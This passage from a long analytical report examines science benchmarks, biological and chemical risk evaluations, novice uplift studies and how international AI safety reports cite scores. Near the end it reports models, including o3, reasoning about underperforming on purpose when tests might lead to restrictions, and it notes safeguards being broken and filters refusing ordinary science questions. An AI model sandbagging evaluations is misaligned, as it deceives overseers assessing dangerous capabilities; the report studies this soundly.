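These results are experimental, but the comparison with people is loose because the typical rate comes from a database of other projects, with other targets and budgets. Claude had up to 12,500 hours on advanced AI chips in a single session, and a 30,000-token prompt on protein design. A controlled test would give two groups of human specialists the same targets, software and computing time, and give one group Claude as well. An average biology score would also not have predicted how much success varied by target, from 90% to none. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein clearly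 worked, and only Opus 4.8, the weaker model overall, succeeded against TNFα, an important target in inflammatory disease.

In a second case, Claude Opus 5 processed a chemical laboratory's raw measurements of one sample. It calculated a purity of 96.4%, close to the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. Claude took 23 minutes to process the magnetic resonance data. The laboratory's records suggest that this step needs only about two minutes of hands-on work, although the laboratory's finished report came four days later. The task was also easier than the spectrum questions on which GPT-5 scored 23%. Those questions require working out the structure of an unknown molecule, whereas Claude had to process the signal and count the hydrogen atoms behind each peak.

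None of the tests measure well whether a model can pick a question worth answering, and exams can't show this at all because they supply the question. The physicist Schwartz (2026) gives an example from theoretical work in *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post on Anthropic's website. Schwartz built a toolkit for exact calculations with Claude, and because similar calculations turn up in many sciences, Claude found links to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The links were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

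### Proofs and other results that can be checked

In mathematics, original work is much stronger evidence of research ability than any benchmark score. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents were solving several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős each month, some of which had been open for decades, and that Claude had improved a longstanding bound concerning the Riemann zeta function. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry. Hall reports that one proof, of a result that carries a million-dollar prize, led to complaints that an AI company had scooped academics. Nobody had the answers to these problems, so a model could not have memorised them, which removes the main doubt about contamination.

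*OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on open problems in theoretical science. *OpenProblemBench* argues that earlier tests, including FrontierScience, measure only demanding prerequisites for research, because the expected result exists before the test begins. Using open problems also removes doubt about the answer key, because a proof can be checked step by step, in some cases by a computer.

How far this carries over to experimental science depends largely on how hard it is to check a model's ideas. Suppose 1% of the ideas are right. If a computer can check 500 of them overnight, the chance that at least one is right is over 99%. If a laboratory can test only 30, the chance is 26%, even though the model is equally good. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders and policymakers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index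 Report 2026* says the clearest breakthroughs so far are in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science.

Binder design resembles mathematics more than most biology does, because a company can make and test hundreds of small proteins in parallel and get a fairly clear yes or no for each. Later in drug development, a trial in animals or patients tests one or a few candidates and can take years. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

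Success in mathematics is evidence that today's models can produce new ideas that experts had missed. It doesn't show that they can tell a good experimental idea from a bad one before anyone tests it, which matters most to a laboratory that can run only 30 tests. A better test of that skill would have a model and specialists each rank untested hypotheses. Researchers would then run the experiments and check whether the model's top-ranked hypotheses did better than the specialists'.

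### Errors in both directions

A research director who chose a model by its GPQA score could badly overestimate how well it would perform in research. Gemini 3.8 Flash would look almost as good as GPT-6 Astra, and a model that answers retrosynthesis questions well would seem able to plan a synthesis. This error is most likely when the work has many steps that depend on each other, when nobody has defined the question, or when checking results takes a lot of time or money.

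It is also a mistake to read a low score as a limit on what AI can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on CritPt, for example, was less than half its score in the physicists' audit. A laboratory that rejected AI for metal chemistry because the models gave weak answers about electronic properties would have missed the models' successful search. A model can also score low because it lacks a tool, such as software that a chemist would need to answer the same question.

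Overestimating a model wastes time and money for someone who wants help with research, but underestimating it may be the more serious mistake for someone judging what it makes possible, including harmful uses. One benchmark can't guard equally against both errors, so its users need to decide which they would rather risk.

### What the next tests could give up

In May 2026, Epoch AI proposed giving up at least one of the old tests' four features: they use only text, their tasks are short, they are easy to grade, and humans do better on them than AI.

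The smallest change to text-only benchmarks is to add images. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, and people can probably complete the task in under half an hour. Many scientific instruments produce images, so similar tests would suit laboratory work.

Longer tasks test whether a model can keep its work consistent over days or weeks. Epoch AI suggests testing this with large software projects and long runs of strategy games, in which a person would improve with practice. Terminal-Bench-Science is a partial step toward such tasks, though a program must still be able to grade the outcome.

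Benchmarks could include most of what scientists produce if answers didn't have to be easy to grade. Epoch AI suggests using the judging that professions already do, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions alongside those of the contestants. An AI system could likewise submit a paper to a conference and compete for its best paper award. FrontierScience's research problems are a compromise, since they accept free-form answers but use another model to grade them.

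The fourth option, going beyond what people can do, includes open problems and tasks with no fixed maximum, such as making a program run faster. Neither kind saturates when a model reaches human level.

Epoch AI wants to keep some reasoning questions. A model's final score on a long project doesn't show why it failed, but a set of short questions may locate the weak step. The Scientific Discovery Evaluation uses questions this way when it traces poor results in a physics project to poor answers about the same physics. The pattern reverses in other cases, such as retrosynthesis, so the diagnosis needs to be checked against the project itself.

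All four options still allow a benchmark to run without a laboratory. The binder experiment suggests another kind of test, in which models submit designs, an outside company makes them, and experimental results determine the score. If the targets were new, contamination and faulty answer keys would matter much less. But each round would take weeks and cost far more than marking an exam, so the test would have to give up scoring a model on the day it comes out, a feature that isn't on Epoch AI's list.

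## How science scores enter judgements about biological and chemical risk

Developers and government institutes give models biology and chemistry questions to find out early whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Nobody can test this directly. Even a study that comes close could break the Biological Weapons Convention or national security law, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the International AI Safety Report, and its results might help an attacker. Questions are safer and cheaper, and evaluators can use them before a model's release. They also test abilities a model would need to be much use to a beginner, such as working out why a cell culture died.

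### From a question score to a release decision

A full assessment goes on to slower tests that are closer to real use. In longer tasks, a model writes a laboratory protocol or does design work on a computer, and a grader marks the result against a rubric. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good it is. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model, and both groups usually have internet access. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes biological tests of all three types.

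The developer then compares the results with a threshold in its safety framework, a policy that commits it to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given capability. OpenAI has a High threshold, for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical threshold above it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biological evaluations for each threshold. A model rated High can still be released. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models have this rating for biology and chemistry, and OpenAI released them with safeguards.

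### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the question test that risk assessments cite most prominently. It measures practical troubleshooting in a virology laboratory and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. It has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that in the original 2025 study, the best model scored 43.8% and virologists answering in their own areas scored 22.1%.

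Scores have kept rising. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, and Claude Mythos Preview later scored 57.4%, according to *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card. The latest result comes from SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological filters off, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and an expert baseline of 21.6%.

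The scoring rule explains much of why experts scored only 22% in their own field. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a test-taker must pick out all the correct ones and no others. If a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly with independent probability *q*, the chance of a fully correct answer is *q*⁶. Under these assumptions, the experts' 22% corresponds to judging 78% of statements correctly, and the model's 61% to judging 92% correctly.

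SecureBio also ran an updated version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra again scored about 61%, so shortcuts probably explain little of its result. It did worse than earlier models on two other tests, which covered molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio describes the changes overall as mixed, not a step up.

### Protocols, troubleshooting and the UK trends

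The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of government testing of models released up to October 2025. The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024, and the best later scored up to 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, or about 61% on the biology set.

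A subset of these questions covers problems that come up during laboratory work. Experts scored 44% on the biology part and 38% on chemistry. The first model passed the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested outscored them. The best scores were about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44% in biology. On questions with photographs, such as a picture of colonies in a dish, models did not beat experts until mid-2025.

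The institute also had models write complete protocols. An AI judge scored each one out of ten, and a score below five meant the protocol lacked something essential. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. Models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a design but struggled to put a whole design together in the right order.

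The institute withholds its riskier tasks, which makes the answers less likely to leak. But outsiders can't audit these tasks as physicists audited CritPt, so nobody outside the institute knows how many of the official answers are wrong. Developers also run similar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still lists a protocol test, a troubleshooting test and a virology test among its risk evaluations.

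### What low and high scores can show

A low score can be good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it has one. Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that, before any test, an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could help a novice succeed in a laboratory. A model that could would almost certainly know the facts, so it would score high 95% of the time. A model that couldn't might know the facts anyway, and would score high 60% of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model could help is

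(0.3 × 0.05)/(0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 5%.

After a high score it is

(0.3 × 0.95)/(0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 40%.

The low score nearly settles the matter and the high score barely moves it.

A low score is less reassuring if the evaluator elicited the model's abilities poorly. With poor prompts or no tools, a capable model might score low half the time and an incapable one 70% of the time, so a low score would leave a 23% chance that the model is capable. The UK institute found that better tools and prompts raised one model's score on cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 points, and it says its results may generally underestimate what models can do.

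The simplest cause of a misleadingly low score is refusal. If an evaluator marks refusals as wrong, the score reflects the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge, as happened with Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. SecureBio therefore asks for model versions without safeguards and leaves any remaining refusals out of the score. A model might also underperform deliberately if it recognises a test. The UK institute found that models can do this when told to, but had no evidence that they do it unprompted.

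Even perfect elicitation doesn't help if the test covers the wrong things. VCT measures advice on virology, so an evaluator could learn little from a low score about chemical weapons or about whether a model can run specialised design software. Bengio and colleagues note that chemical weapons have received less attention than biological ones.

### What uplift studies found on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices VCT and seven other sets of biology tasks, all done at a computer. One group could use models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the other had only the internet.

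| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

The study's main finding is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of scores. Average accuracy more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%. The written tests, including VCT, relied on only ten people without a science background, each of whom answered many questions. Another 47 people with technical training did the programming and design tasks. On one of these, a long virology problem, AI made no clear difference, perhaps because everyone had received the key scientific paper.

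Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, experts scored 32.5%, and novices assisted by models scored 25.3%. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much it helps an inexperienced user.

The UK institute ran a similar comparison for protocol writing. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

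### What happened in a real laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no protocols or human help.

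Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed significance. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people than in the other group reaching each of 21 steps out of the 22 tracked. In a combined analysis added after seeing the data, the team estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

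The main result rules out less than it seems to, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. So few people finished that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI roughly tripled the rate, from 6.6% to about 20%.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the chat records and notebooks and found another cause for the result, which many readers had taken as evidence for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't get from text. One task required participants to choose materials from a supplied set before assembling anything, a decision made at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several materials that happened to include the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.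 Only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and done as well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since the 29 may have been more able than the others. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but the reanalysis included no new laboratory experiments to measure it.

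Question scores and uplift studies give consistent results for work on a computer, but not for laboratory work. Models of the generation that had doubled the virologists' score on VCT produced no measurable gain in finished laboratory work. This is partly because the models gave wrong advice that a virology test didn't catch, and partly because good advice doesn't always lead to a working experiment.

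All of these studies are about novices. The trial's null result offers little reassurance about people with laboratory training, who already have the skills its participants lacked. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development.

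### Why developers added safeguards in 2025

Several developers added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, although they had not established that a model could give novices meaningful help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of protections, because it could not rule out such help. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as High capability for the first time, and called this a precaution in the absence of "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind added protections when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

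Question scores were only one reason for that doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that models without safeguards substantially helped people in an Anthropic trial, which used harmless tasks as stand-ins for acquiring a weapon. Earlier uplift studies, which had few participants and used older models, had found small effects or none. Zhang and colleagues say such studies usually have eight to ten participants.

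Larger studies are slow and expensive. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable "red teams" across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025 and appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.

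### How much the questions counted for Claude Mythos Preview

The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has results from most stages of the chain. The model's VCT score was nine points above that of Claude Opus 4.6 and more than twice the experts'. In a virology uplift trial, participants without the model earned 27% of the available points on average, and those with an agent version of it earned 68%. Participants using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. If one critical failure is enough to ruin an attempt, as the name suggests, the typical assisted participant was still far from success, which VCT could not have shown.

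Removing the VCT score from the card would probably not have changed the outcome, because the previous model had also scored far above the experts. There is also no longer much dispute about the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, explains that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. The company now focuses its analysis on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report.

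Troubleshooting questions have little bearing on that higher threshold. Another result from the Mythos Preview card is more relevant. On a task of predicting what a biological sequence does, the model's average performance was above the 75th percentile of leading American specialists in machine learning for biology. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a comparable shift at OpenAI. One new test has the model predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model cannot have learned the answers from the literature, but the sample is so small that the standard error could be as large as 11 percentage points if each result counted as one right-or-wrong prediction.

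The release decision was mostly about safeguards. For the next generation, Anthropic released only the filtered Fable 5 for general use and kept Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the finding that led to a change was also about safeguards, specifically refusals. SecureBio found that an early version with its filters off refused only 2% of requests on a test of evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

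### Precaution and its critics

The case for precaution is mainly about the size of the possible harm. Let *p* be the chance that an unprotected model contributes to a catastrophe, *e* the share of that risk which safeguards remove, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

If the harm would be a million times the cost of safeguards, and safeguards halve the risk, they are worth their cost whenever *p*, the probability of harm without them, is above two in a million. No question test or uplift study can bring an estimate of *p* down that low. Defenders of precaution add that attackers' lack of laboratory experience may do little to protect the public. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that this inexperience is unreliable protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory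 skills.

Critics can answer that the same formula would justify restricting almost anything if someone imagines a large enough harm. They can also object that the test results are no longer informative. VCT isn't strictly saturated, since 61% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but every leading model now beats the experts by a wide margin. If every model passes a test, a pass leaves the 30% chance in the example unchanged. A safeguard triggered by such a test would in effect apply to every new model. An attacker also still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials, which some experts quoted by Bengio and colleagues consider serious obstacles for novices.

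Precaution has a downside too, because filters like Claude Fable 5's also block many ordinary graduate science questions. Its benefit depends on *e*, which was small for some models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past safeguards. Stronger protections help. The UK institute needed 10 minutes to break one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

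The critics are right about the question scores, which no longer support a decision either way. That doesn't make the safeguards a mistake, because the original uncertainty remains, and the uplift evidence is compatible with anything from no effect to a more than doubled success rate. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more informative than another virology score. The trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

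## How international assessments present the evidence

Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models themselves, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Their officials depend on expert panels to interpret benchmark results. The main international efforts are this UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

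### Authors, mandates and review

Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support an international report on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) followed in January 2025. The field was moving too fast for one publication a year, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published a shorter *First Key Update* in October. A second update, on risk management, came out in November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). Bengio and colleagues published the second full report in February 2026.

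The UN General Assembly created its own panel in 2025. According to a United Nations press release (2026), the panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. A full report is due in 2027.

| Document | Written by | Mandate | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Report, January 2025 | 96 experts, including advisers | Bletchley Park summit | Advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
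| First Key Update, October 2025 | Bengio, two lead writers and a writing group of 16 | Same | Technical feedback from the advisory panel |
| Second Report, February 2026 | Over 30 writers | Same | Outside specialists, advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society |
| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | 40 panel members | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Broad agreement among the members |

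The second Report had the most elaborate review. Companies that commented on the draft include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose models the Report assesses. The writing team had the final say. Governments nominated people to the advisory panel but did not have to endorse the text. Australia's representative for the Key Update was Liming Zhu of the research agency CSIRO, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity and do not have to agree with every point.

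The Safety Report and the UN panel are less independent of each other than their mandates suggest. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The second Report and the UN panel also both take their main benchmark chart from Epoch AI, so if they agree about a score, it is mostly because they are citing the same measurement.

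### Checking the scores

In the foreword to the first Report, Bengio wrote that new models did markedly better on tests of scientific reasoning. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response, quotes the Report's admission that it is hard "to reliably estimate and describe the capabilities of general-purpose AI".

The later documents give figures for the claim. In the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues report that the best models could answer about 26% of HLE in August 2025. They also mention progress on GPQA Diamond, but give no score. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion article that the chair and lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, published on the same day, gives figures of about 85% for GPQA Diamond and 25% for HLE. The table compares each document's figures with the scores that evaluators and developers had published by then.

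| Document | Figure | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Key Update | HLE: about 26% | Grok 4 Heavy had 44.4% with tools |
| Opinion article | GPQA Diamond: about 85% | Vals AI measured 88.1% for Grok 4 |
| Second Report | GPQA Diamond: over 80% | Vals AI measured 91.7% for Gemini 3 Pro |
| UN panel | GPQA Diamond: around 95% | Vals AI measured 95.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| UN panel | HLE: 45% | Scale AI measured 46.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools; Claude Mythos Preview had 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them |

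None of the figures overstates what models could do. The second Report's "over 80%" is accurate but imprecise. For this figure, the Report cites Google's own report on Gemini 2.5, which it marks with an asterisk because the source is an AI company. Gemini 3 Pro, already on the Report's list of example models, had answered 92% of the questions correctly. The figure is also lower than the one the chair and lead writers had published four months earlier.

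The HLE figures are low for a different reason. Both appear to come from tests without tools. Testing this way is reasonable because it keeps the comparison between models fair, but neither document states the condition next to the number. The UN panel's chart labels its vertical axis "Best published score", although developers had published scores 12 to 20 points higher by the end of April 2026.

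The opinion article also puts the best HLE score at the beginning of 2025 at about 5%, while the UN panel gives 8% at about the same time. A rise to 25% is fivefold from 5% and about threefold from 8%. Neither ratio means much, because HLE's organisers had removed most of the questions that 2024 models could answer.

### One benchmark, two versions

The largest disagreement concerns FrontierMath. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the opinion article that the best score rose from about 10% at the start of 2025 to about 25% in October. The United Nations panel reports 19% for January 2025 and 88% for 2026. Its chart specifies Tiers 1–3 of the benchmark but no version number.

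The likely explanation is that the panel used scores from the corrected version, which Epoch AI released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that models got no credit on the faulty problems, and that these were about as hard as the others once corrected. A model that scores 19% on the corrected set would then have scored

0.58 × 19% ≈ 11%

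on the original, close to the opinion article's 10%. Different models or settings could also account for the difference.

By the same calculation, the 25% from October 2025 corresponds to about 43% on the corrected set. On that single scale, the best score rose by about 45 points in well under a year, which is very fast. An official who read both documents would conclude that it had risen by 63 points.

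### "Exceeded PhD-level expert performance"

In the introduction to the second Report, Bengio and colleagues write that leading systems answer "PhD-level science questions as well as subject-matter experts". In a later section, they make the stronger claim that models exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond. They cite only the original GPQA paper from 2023, which can supply the experts' scores but not the scores of models released two years later.

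The Report's figure of "over 80%" does not establish the claim, because GPQA's experts scored 81.2% on the Diamond questions. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2 points above the experts. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's 91.7% is 10.5 points above the experts, or nearly four standard errors. The claim was therefore correct when the Report came out, but a reader who followed the citations would not have found the evidence for it.

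The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026) lists among the achievements of 2025 that leading systems "exceeded PhD-level expert performance on science benchmarks". This is hardly stronger than the Report's own wording, and it keeps the qualifier "on science benchmarks". The 2025 date is right only if publicly available models are compared with the 81.2% scored by GPQA's own experts. In 2024, o1 had already beaten the experts OpenAI recruited, and that December OpenAI announced a score of 87.7% for o3, which it had not yet released.

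The press release changes the meaning more in its next clause, which is about software. According to the press release, AI can complete some tasks that take a programmer "multiple hours", while the Report lists as a key development that agents can reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour. Both figures are based on results in the Report, where agents succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 to 30 minutes. The press release gives the longer duration without the success rate.

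The press release also keeps the Report's point that performance is uneven, and warns that some models can tell a test from real use. It omits the Report's central caveat about benchmarks, that good test results often don't carry over to practical work. A journalist who read only this would learn that AI had beaten PhDs at science tests without learning why that might not matter much in a laboratory.

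### Exam problems and novel insight

The second Report presents the evidence most carefully in a table of tasks that "most experts agree" AI can and cannot do. The "can" list includes solving "well-posed, exam-style maths and science problems at graduate level" and contributing to research through literature reviews and data analysis. The "cannot" list includes solving problems that need novel insight or "heavy compositional reasoning" (combining many steps that depend on each other) and carrying out projects that take several days without supervision.

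The first list is well worded because "well-posed" and "exam-style" describe GPQA accurately and are part of the claim, so nobody can quote it without the restriction. The second list is harder to defend. The table cites no survey of experts and gives no test for whether a problem needs novel insight. Without such a test, a sceptic can always decide, after a model solves a problem, that the problem didn't need novel insight. By August 2026, AI agents were solving several of Erdős's open problems a month, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary reading of the list.

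Bengio and colleagues call AI's capabilities "jagged" because a system may do well at a difficult task and fail at one that seems easier. Models that answer expert-level science questions can still miscount the objects in a picture, and agents can fail at a task when a pop-up advertisement appears. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A high GPQA score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is competent at tasks easier than graduate physics.

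### The evaluation gap

The Report calls the difference between test results and real performance the "evaluation gap". Its executive summary says that tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world, without specifying whether they tend to overstate or understate either. The chapter on capabilities adds that benchmarks often seem to overstate practical usefulness.

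In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of the more reliable versions, so users could not tell from the scores which version to trust.

In a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was speeding them up. A further study found that a model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model perform together.

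These studies justify caution about benchmarks in general, but none of them compares GPQA or HLE scores with scientific work, so they can't show how large the gap is in science. Benchmarks may also understate rather than overstate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the Report that results depend on the prompt and the examples, so it is hard to prove that a system can't do something dangerous.

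### The UN panel's six measurement problems

The United Nations panel lists measurement problems directly after its benchmark chart, under a heading about capabilities advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. The panel does not apply the list to particular benchmarks, but the right-hand column of this table applies it to GPQA, HLE and the biology tests used in risk assessments.

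| Problem | Likely effect on science scores |
|---|---|
| Companies design the safety tests and choose which data to share | Hard to know, because outsiders can't check |
| Models memorise published answers | Scores too high |
| Tests have become too easy | The best models look equal |
| Models can mislead evaluators | Scores possibly too low on dangerous topics |
| Models may recognise that they are in a test | Scores possibly too low on dangerous topics |
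| Agents use tools and work for long periods | None, but short questions miss what agents can do |

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The second Report gives examples from tests of OpenAI's o3. In one test, the model received questions about dangerous capabilities and a warning that a high score might lead its developer to remove that knowledge. In its reasoning, the model wrote that this might be a test of alignment and that perhaps it should do badly on purpose to be deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

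A model's ability to recognise a test matters a great deal for risk assessment, where a low score is supposed to be reassuring. It does little to explain a score of 95% on GPQA Diamond, because a model that recognises the exam still has to find the answers. The model might try harder on a test than in ordinary work, but the extra effort would not add to its knowledge. Much of the panel's list is therefore about whether tests can rule out danger, and only part of it applies to the scores in the panel's chart.

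The panel describes three responses:

- **Tests in working environments.** Evaluators can replace fixed questions with tasks in which the model has to carry out the work, as Terminal-Bench-Science does. These are harder to memorise and closer to real use, but cost more to build, and the panel finds that few organisations have invested enough in them.
- **Looking inside the model.** Researchers can read a model's written reasoning, or train a program on its internal activity to estimate whether it is being honest. The first works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer. The second requires access that companies rarely give to outsiders.
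- **Measurement after release.** Developers can share anonymised patterns of use, and users can report incidents. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain incident databases. This approach misses much of the use of open models, which people can download and run without the developer's knowledge.

These responses address some of the problems better than others. Testing in working environments helps with memorised answers and easy tests, and studying a model's internals is aimed at deception. Solving the problem of company-run tests requires someone other than the companies to do the testing, which the panel recognises when it compares AI with medicines and aircraft. It writes that without such independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

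### Whether the caveats change the claims

The Key Update qualifies its benchmark results well. Its summary reports top scores on graduate-level science problems and immediately adds that these tests use multiple-choice questions and narrower proofs rather than open-ended tasks like real-world ones. A footnote explains that "reasoning" describes what models visibly do and does not imply human-like thought. The text also reports that scores can fall by as much as 65% when questions are reworded.

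The table of tasks in the second Report includes the restriction in the claim itself. The United Nations panel is less careful. Its executive summary lists "expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science" among AI's capabilities, and the panel introduces GPQA Diamond as a test of scientific reasoning. Experiments with the question format suggest that a GPQA score reflects a mixture of knowledge, reasoning and test technique. The third problem the panel describes, that easy tests can no longer separate the best models, applies to the 95% score it quoted a page earlier, but the panel doesn't make the connection.

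None of these passages gives a margin of error or an estimate of the highest attainable score. This matters little for GPQA Diamond but more for HLE, where faulty questions probably limit the highest attainable score to somewhere between 79% and 85%. A score of 45% would then be more than half of what a perfect test-taker could get.

The most serious omission from these assessments is wrong answer keys. The Key Update discusses contamination, the dominance of English and the simplicity of test problems. The second Report's account of the evaluation gap adds multiple-choice shortcuts and deliberate underperformance, and the UN panel lists six problems. None of these lists includes wrong answer keys, though the evidence was available. FutureHouse published its audit of HLE three months before the Key Update, and Epoch AI announced serious errors in FrontierMath two months before the UN report.

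The omission biases readers toward underestimating the models. Contamination and multiple-choice shortcuts inflate scores, so an official who takes the caveats seriously will adjust every score downward. But errors in the HLE and FrontierMath answer keys have mostly made good models look worse, so the official should have adjusted those scores upward.

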